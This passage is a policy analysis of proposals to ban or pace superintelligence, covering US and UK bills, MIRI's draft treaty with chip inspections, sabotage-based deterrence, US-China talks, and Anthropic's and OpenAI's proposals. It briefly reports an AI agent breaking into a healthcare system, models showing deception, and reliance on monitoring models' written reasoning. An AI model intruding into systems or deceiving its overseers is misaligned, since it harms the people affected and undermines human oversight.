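On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency', urges Congress to pause advanced* reports that he cited a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks and an OpenAI agent that had broken into Australia's healthcare system. He conceded that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". The attacks he listed are a strong argument for controlling current agents, but they support a ban on superintelligence only if we expect more capable systems to fail in the same way and do much more harm.

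Donald Trump is the larger obstacle. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, although it includes measures against national security risks. In June he set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that it is voluntary. In a September speech at the United Nations, quoted by Roll Call, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

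An executive order cannot override a statute, so Congress could still require licences. But opponents in the Senate can normally block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. If the president vetoed it, overriding him would take two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Sanders would therefore need many Republican votes, even with Democratic majorities.

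If the ban has to wait for a new president, it cannot become law before late January 2029. By the earlier estimates, the chance that somebody has built AGI by the end of 2028 is about 20% if the three views of AI progress get equal weight, and 8% if the slow view gets most of the weight. Supporters seem to be preparing for that delay. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that they want Democratic presidential candidates to take up the issue.

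Some people who want strong regulation still oppose the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and thinks a pause of several years might be necessary, but rejects a permanent ban imposed by one country alone. He was responding to the summary of 3 September. The bill as introduced raised the threshold for superintelligence but kept the ban permanent, so his main objection still applies. The sponsors answer the charge of acting alone by saying that the bill would make a global ban official American policy, to be pursued through treaties, allies and export controls.

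Amodei also wants a law, though a weaker one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* summarises his November proposal, which would require independent safety tests and let the government block unsafe models. He called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar replied that "laws are better" than blog posts. Ten House members from both parties have asked House leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. If the ban fails, Congress could pass something closer to Amodei's proposal, but that would also conflict with Trump's refusal to require licences.

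### Prospects in London

Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an ordinary MP make a short speech for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time. The second reading of Sobel's bill, the first debate on its principle, was due on Friday 13 November. There seems to be no press report of a debate or vote that day. Such bills often wait behind others that have priority, and if time runs out, a single MP can stop one by calling "object".

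More than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, lists 15 former ministers among them, and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories come from several parties but make up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. They also want Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a treaty. Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians in a wider coalition that supports a less demanding measure, binding rules on the most powerful AI.

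The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It had told the House of Lords in November 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but that existing rules already covered AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its position had shifted slightly by September 2026, when ministers were considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted* (2026). Emergency powers and inspections like those in the draft would fit that description, and ministers could adopt them without accepting the ban.

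## Enforcing a ban across borders

The strongest practical objection to a ban is that if one country stops, others will continue. An American law would bind the laboratories now in the lead, but a Chinese company could keep working and build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues largely accept this. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

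Published measures of the gap roughly agree with the six-month figure. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. In 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lagged by about three months. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its new open-weight model scored 46.3 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Index points don't convert neatly into months. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so public tests may understate their lead.

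A halt by the United States alone could delay superintelligence by more than six months, because Chinese developers have fewer good chips and would have nobody to learn from once they reached the frontier. But by the earlier calculation, even a six-month delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points to be worthwhile, and it might not do that if the Chinese developers who take the lead are no more careful than the American ones were. The case for a national ban therefore depends heavily on whether it leads to an international one.

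### When rivals would stop

Suppose a country gains 10 points if it builds a superintelligence first and the system works as intended, and loses 10 if it comes second. In a catastrophe, every country loses 100. If two countries race, each is equally likely to win, so the gain from winning and the loss from coming second cancel out on average. These invented numbers show how the best choice depends on the risk of catastrophe. The table gives the average result for one country.

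| Its choice | The rival halts | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, if the risk of catastrophe is 2% | 0 | −11.8 |
| Race, if the risk is 2% | 7.8 | −2 |
| Halt, if the risk is 20% | 0 | −28 |
| Race, if the risk is 20% | −12 | −20 |

At a 2% risk, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −2 each, although they would do better if both halted. At a 20% risk, each country does best by copying the other. Neither gains by breaking a joint halt, but both will still race if each doubts that the other will halt.

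With these payoffs, halting is the better choice when

chance that the rival halts > (1 − *p*) ÷ (10 × *p*),

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe. A government that puts the risk at 20% needs only a 40% chance that its rival will halt. At 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, it needs 90%. Below about 9%, no amount of trust is enough. Inspections can raise a government's confidence in its rival, but they can't persuade a leader who thinks the technology is safe.

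Some of the people involved seem willing to halt if others do. Hunt notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. Trump, by contrast, has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he added that people have to be careful with it.

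### Who would run MIRI's agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty for governments that don't trust each other. The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later admit other powers. The council could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body under a director-general would handle inspections and definitions, and would pass everything it learned to American and Chinese intelligence agencies, which would also investigate on their own.

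Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement.

The main weakness of MIRI's draft is its rule for inspecting a suspicious site. A government would have to grant access within 24 hours, but only after the executive council had unanimously approved the inspection. China or the United States could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, though a veto would at least warn the other side that something was wrong. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. However, no member had requested one in the convention's first 28 years.

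### Finding the chips

Governments would first require owners of the largest clusters of AI chips to report them. Investigators would check the reports against manufacturers' sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Owners of large sites could keep their chips in place under supervision, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move theirs to a monitored site and use them remotely.

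Scher and colleagues set the schedule so that inspectors find a cluster of a given size at about the time it could finish one prohibited training run.

| Size of hidden cluster | Time to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 |

These times assume fast 8-bit arithmetic. The draft's main text requires countries to register every covered cluster within 120 days, which is stricter than the schedule. Negotiators would have to choose between them, and the schedule's longer period is more realistic. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A thousand H100s need about 1.4 megawatts with their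 cooling, which would not stand out at a factory.

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records will not account for every chip. The US government was still investigating suspected smuggling in November 2026, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If inspectors found 99% of a million smuggled chips, the remaining 10,000 could still exceed the treaty's training limit in little more than a day.

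However, passing the limit once would not produce superintelligence. Repeating the training of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 1.6 years on 10,000 hidden chips and 16 years on 1,000. The agreement could therefore survive many small failures, as long as better training methods didn't make small clusters much more powerful. A hidden site with tens of thousands of chips would be a serious threat, but it would be much easier to find.

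### Watching new chips and what they do

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML alone supplies the machines that print their finest circuits. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Production would stop where tracking was impossible.

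This supply chain may not stay so concentrated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own. Mint reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China is developing competing ones. American export controls give China another reason to build its own supply chain. The longer governments wait, the more factories inspectors will have to watch, including some whose owners have worked for years to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

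At the monitored sites, inspectors would check that the chips were running approved models and not training new ones. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training usually needs much faster connections than running a finished model. That works less well for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its training generating attempts. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

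The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, so continuous surveillance of this kind has a precedent. But Scher and colleagues think reliable monitoring built into the chips themselves may need another two to five years of development. Until then, inspectors would have to be physically present, including at some military and intelligence sites. The draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, which would make it easier for governments to sign but also give them an obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

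One of the draft's assumptions already looks out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR's finding that AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic suggests this has changed. Inspectors would now also have to know whether a company's existing models were doing AI research. That is much harder to verify than whether the company is training a new model, and would require examining how customers use the models.

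### Watching researchers

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. Under their draft, American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in companies that might be doing forbidden research. Anyone who reported a violation could get asylum abroad, along with their family.

A large secret project would probably leave signs, such as well-known researchers who suddenly stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people looking for a different approach to AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect. Inspectors would have little to find until those people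 needed a large cluster to test their idea, and the agreement would fail if they never needed one.

### Countries that stay out or leave

Only countries that joined the ban could buy or run large numbers of AI chips, which would give most countries a reason to join. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese pressure to bring in nearly everyone else. Members could punish outsiders with trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, or ask the UN Security Council to act.

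If that failed, the draft would allow "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. A member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could attack without the council's approval, and the council would review the decision afterwards. The other members would agree not to retaliate against a measured attack. This is the most dangerous part of the plan, because the evidence might be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British intelligence agencies judged that the country had forbidden weapons that inspectors never found.

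Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes damaged the sites, but Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer check much of what remained. A threat of air strikes is also much less believable against a nuclear power. The United States could probably stop a small country's project by force, but bombing a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. The agreement would therefore depend on its two main members, the United States and China, both continuing to want it.

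A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues admit this would be hard to enforce, and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Each country would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute.

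The draft also leaves existing chips in place, so a country that broke away could start a large training run immediately. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the riskier version because it would let people keep using today's AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described an alternative that needs no treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain total dominance through AI. Each would spy on its rivals' laboratories and sabotage any project that came close. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then attack the data centre's power supply or cooling through the internet,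 and finally bomb the data centre. This threat should deter each side from trying for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The scheme could work even on leaders who are not afraid of losing control of AI. In the earlier table, a country that thinks the risk is 2% gains 7.8 points by racing while its rival halts. If the rival's sabotage would succeed four times out of five, and each success would leave the racing country with a 5-point loss instead of that gain, the expected result of racing falls to about −2.4, so halting would be the better choice. Governments already have many of the spies and hackers the scheme would need.

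But in nuclear deterrence, each side can see an attack, and enough of its own weapons would survive for it to strike back. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND made this comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and warned that threats to attack a rival's AI projects could make conflict more likely. Under the sabotage scheme, a government has to strike before its rival succeeds, based on its own guess about how close the rival is. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much progress at the company had sped up, and a foreign spy would probably know less.

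David Abecassis, who later co-wrote MIRI's treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that waiting until AI systems were improving themselves would leave too little time to respond. An earlier trigger would give more time but would require attacking projects that look much like ordinary commercial AI. Developers could spread their training over several sites or move it underground, and a cyberattack might delay a training run by only a few weeks. Deterrence also doesn't limit development up to the trigger, so both countries could stay close to it for years. Deterrence may be useful as a backup to an agreement, since MIRI's protective actions depend on much the same threat, but it is a poor substitute for inspections that let governments tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

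### What past treaties show

The closest precedent for two rivals inspecting each other is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in four years. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories, where they weighed large vehicles and sometimes X-rayed them. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. The treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks when both think a weapon makes them less safe. Missiles are easier to track than AI systems, though, because they are large and cannot be copied over the internet.

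The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better than many people expected. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. It helped that making bomb material takes large facilities that inspectors can monitor, and that many countries could rely on an ally's weapons instead of building their own. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The world survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it would not survive even one unsafe superintelligence.

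The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union was one of its sponsors, but secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too, which helped keep the programme going.

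Rivals can place little trust in each other's promises without inspections, and protecting informants is very important. Large AI training runs should be easier to detect than a germ laboratory because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. Research into better training methods is harder to detect because, like biological research, it can be done by a small team in an ordinary building.

Hunt prefers the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. It has inspectors, and its members have destroyed the stockpiles they declared. But Syria joined in 2013, gave up its declared chemicals, and, according to international investigators, used sarin again in 2017.

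Supporters of a ban also cite human cloning. Dozens of countries forbid it, and nobody is known to have cloned a person, even though the United Nations passed only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Countries gave up very little by forbidding it, because cloning a person is medically risky and offers hardly any profit and no military advantage. Even so, a related taboo was broken in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twins whose genes he had edited had already been born. A court sent him to prison, which may have discouraged others, but punishing someone after they had built a superintelligence would probably be too late.

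### What governments have agreed so far

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in September 2026 to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin a regular dialogue, but neither government had agreed to stop any AI development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the two sides to meet by November. The Chinese foreign ministry described the dialogue as an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The ministry did not adopt the term but said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

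Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer the call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. A likely case is an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. The attack on Hugging Face shows why a government might need to explain quickly that such an attack was an accident.

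The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never take major military actions without people involved in the decision. This goes further than a 2024 agreement that covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the new commitment. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Beijing's stated position is compatible with a ban, a licence or simply better engineering.

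That same week, the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. The measure is understandable, but China may take it as a sign that the United States wants to win the race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA.

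Scher and colleagues expected slow progress and proposed that governments build up to their treaty in stages. The early stages include a joint declaration by the two leaders, a secure line between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most important systems and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on the ban itself would come later. The hotline and the military understanding fit the early stages, but neither government has announced that it will share data on its chips or training runs. Sharing that data would do more than either measure to build the confidence that a halt requires.

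On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists the compact's four aims: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of developers, and public benefit. Burnham cited a letter from AISI, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. AISI also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

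The compact would not stop development. According to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, Britain wants agreed limits on risk, and the compact is so far only a British proposal. The G20 has a good record of agreeing on wording. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, describes an analysis of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, none of which framed AI governance as a race or a competition. But the AI principles the G20 adopted in 2019 were not binding, and companies and governments raced anyway. Trump has also dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

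Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will be eight times as long by then. AISI plans to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which countries could start using without a treaty. Shared tests and trained inspectors would be useful under almost any later agreement, including a ban, and governments starting from nothing would need several years to develop the tests and train the inspectors.

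## Choosing between a permanent ban, a conditional ban and a speed limit

Shared tests and trained inspectors could support a permanent ban, a temporary one or a speed limit, so governments can start preparing them before choosing a policy. The choice depends on how long the danger is likely to last and whom people trust to decide that it is over.

### Bans with and without an end

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, but a later Congress could repeal it. Americans wrote their ban on alcohol into the Constitution, which is much harder to change than a statute, and still repealed it within 14 years. To end the AI ban, companies would have to persuade Congress and the president, and the sponsors have announced no test for deciding when it should end. The lack of a test protects the ban from lobbying over technical standards. But it also leaves researchers without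 a target, and a government that found a safe method would have to get the law changed before using it.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition, scientific consensus and public buy-in, but doesn't specify who would decide whether they have been met.

A third kind of ban runs for a fixed term. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a ControlAI plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues, proposes measures meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environments, and would require licenses for large training runs. They would use the time to build international institutions and then a science of AI good enough to keep powerful systems under control.

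At the earlier figure of 0.73 percentage points a year, a 20-year halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by nearly 15 points to save as many people now alive as would die because of the delay. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey puts the whole risk at 10%. The plan suits someone who thinks the risk is 30%, or who gives weight to later generations. A fixed term also doesn't adjust to what researchers learn. If they solved alignment in year five, people would wait another 15 years for nothing, and if they hadn't solved it by year 20, governments would have to agree on the ban again.

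### What the AI companies propose

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, asked for tools to slow automated AI research in case people decided to do so. It set no particular speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested a speed limit in May 2023. Under that proposal, the leading developers would agree on how much AI capabilities may grow each year, and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect the largest projects.

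Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers. Current models do show failures such as deception, so researchers can learn more from them.

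In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the overall pace of frontier development. The speed limit is a waiting period. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company could use a much more capable model for safety work during the first 60 to 90 days, but not to improve the next frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. It would also set capability thresholds, and regulators could block models that passed them without matching progress in safety. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power, but he gives no values for the thresholds.

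Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it. While Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That suggests a short delay can be useful, and also that the company had been developing frontier models with many unfixed security problems.

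### How much time a waiting period gains

A waiting period costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. For each new model,

time lost = waiting period × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one).

If the old model lets them work at 80% of the speed, a 60-day wait costs 12 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up its own development. A 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Nobody can test the forecasting model yet, but the 60-day wait would have to be about three times as effective as these figures suggest to gain the year Amodei hopes for.

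By the earlier break-even figure, a four-month delay needs to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.25 percentage points to be worthwhile. The objection to this speed limit is therefore that it might achieve very little, while a 20-year halt might sacrifice too much.

Many critics want far more time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing. Under the project's plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years, according to Semafor's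 *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

Häggström earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85 km/h. The comparison works only if the edge is close and falling over it is fatal, which is what the two sides disagree about.

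Amodei rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a pause that included China would remove only the first reason, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would notice if it weren't. Amodei has promised that the company would stop if it couldn't develop AI safely, but it can keep that promise only if it can recognize the problem.

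Outsiders can't easily check the voluntary measures either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, notes that only Anthropic knew the original training date and can see when training begins, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The critic still believes the delay happened, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the rest if they had full access, but Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not quite given them the employee-like access they promised.

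Anthropic's lobbying makes some people doubt the legislative proposal too. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who likes many of Amodei's ideas but says the one federal bill Anthropic has promoted, an industry draft from October, included none of them and would have overridden some state AI laws. Congress could settle these doubts by introducing a bill that matches the essay and asking Anthropic for its position.

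### OpenAI's movable ceiling

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's proposal. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. They argue that "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI", a system far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control.

Suppose an aligned system redesigns a country's financial regulations. The new rules work well, but no economist can follow the reasoning behind them. Officials approve the next proposal because the last one succeeded, and after ten years they can't run the economy without the system. People no longer make any of the important decisions, even though the system has never disobeyed anyone.

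A perfectly aligned system might know that people want to stay in charge and limit itself to advice they can check, at least if it were the only such system and worked for one careful government. But governments and companies that acted on advice without checking it would move faster than those that checked, and competition could push everyone to do the same, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. If OpenAI is right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify lifting a ban, and "controllably" in the 2025 Statement would be a separate requirement.

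Under a speed limit, the ceiling on AI capability would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. The second condition could accidentally cancel the limit. If a person with an AI assistant counts as more capable, each new model would raise the ceiling.

Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough to pass each limit. OpenAI wants the test for the first limit to be "monitorability", meaning whether people can still tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and OpenAI warns that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

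Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit would be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. Altman himself called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Until someone fills in those details, a company could endorse the limit without changing anything it does. OpenAI has, however, suggested how to measure the limit.

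### Whether perplexity could carry a legal limit

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are those probabilities,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*,

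and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is ln 64 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. The last two columns follow from his numbers if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as developers usually do.

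| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Small gains in prediction came with very large gains in ability. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a set level of perplexity until they reach a stated milestone in monitoring, such as finding a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

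Perplexity has two advantages over computing power as a legal limit. It reflects better training methods, so regulators wouldn't have to lower the limit every year to keep up with them. Developers can also predict it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast the model's final score from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A developer could therefore estimate before a training run whether it would break the law and check the score during it, which is impossible with most tests of capability.

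The biggest weakness is that perplexity mostly doesn't reflect what developers do after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet by METR's figures, GPT-5's time horizon was about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

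Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 760, but one company divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. The first model scores 0.76 and the second 0.84, so a legal minimum of 0.8 would forbid the first and allow the second. Regulators could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead. They would also need their own secret test text, because OpenAI measured its scores on its internal code, which nobody else can use. Companies now compete to lower their perplexity, but under a legal limit some would try to score worse, for instance by leaving out training data that resembled the test.

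Nobody knows how low perplexity can go either. Some text is impossible to predict, so there must be a floor. If the floor for log-perplexity is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same step removes about an eighth. So regulators couldn't tell how much danger the next small step would add. Pachocki also admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

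Perplexity also doesn't compare AI with people, which OpenAI's ceiling is supposed to do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, so AI became superhuman on this measure years ago.

Perplexity could serve as an early trigger for inspection. If a model scored below an agreed level, its developer would have to stop and let inspectors test it. Perplexity would be a poor test of whether a developer had committed a crime, because a company could keep its model's score above that level and still add the forbidden abilities through later training.

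### What would count as scientific consensus

The Statement's first condition is that scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably". The AI Impacts surveys show that they are far from agreeing now. A ban that ends on this condition needs a definition of consensus that a government could apply, and any definition gives somebody power over when the ban ends.

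Suppose a conditional ban can be lifted only if 95 scientists on a panel of 100 put the risk of catastrophe below one in a thousand. Six committed opponents could then keep the ban in force forever. If a simple majority were enough, the ban could end while 49 of them expected a disaster. Choosing the panel is just as hard as setting the voting threshold. Employees of AI companies know the most about frontier models, but many own shares that would gain value if the ban were lifted. Excluding these employees would remove many of the people best placed to find a flaw.

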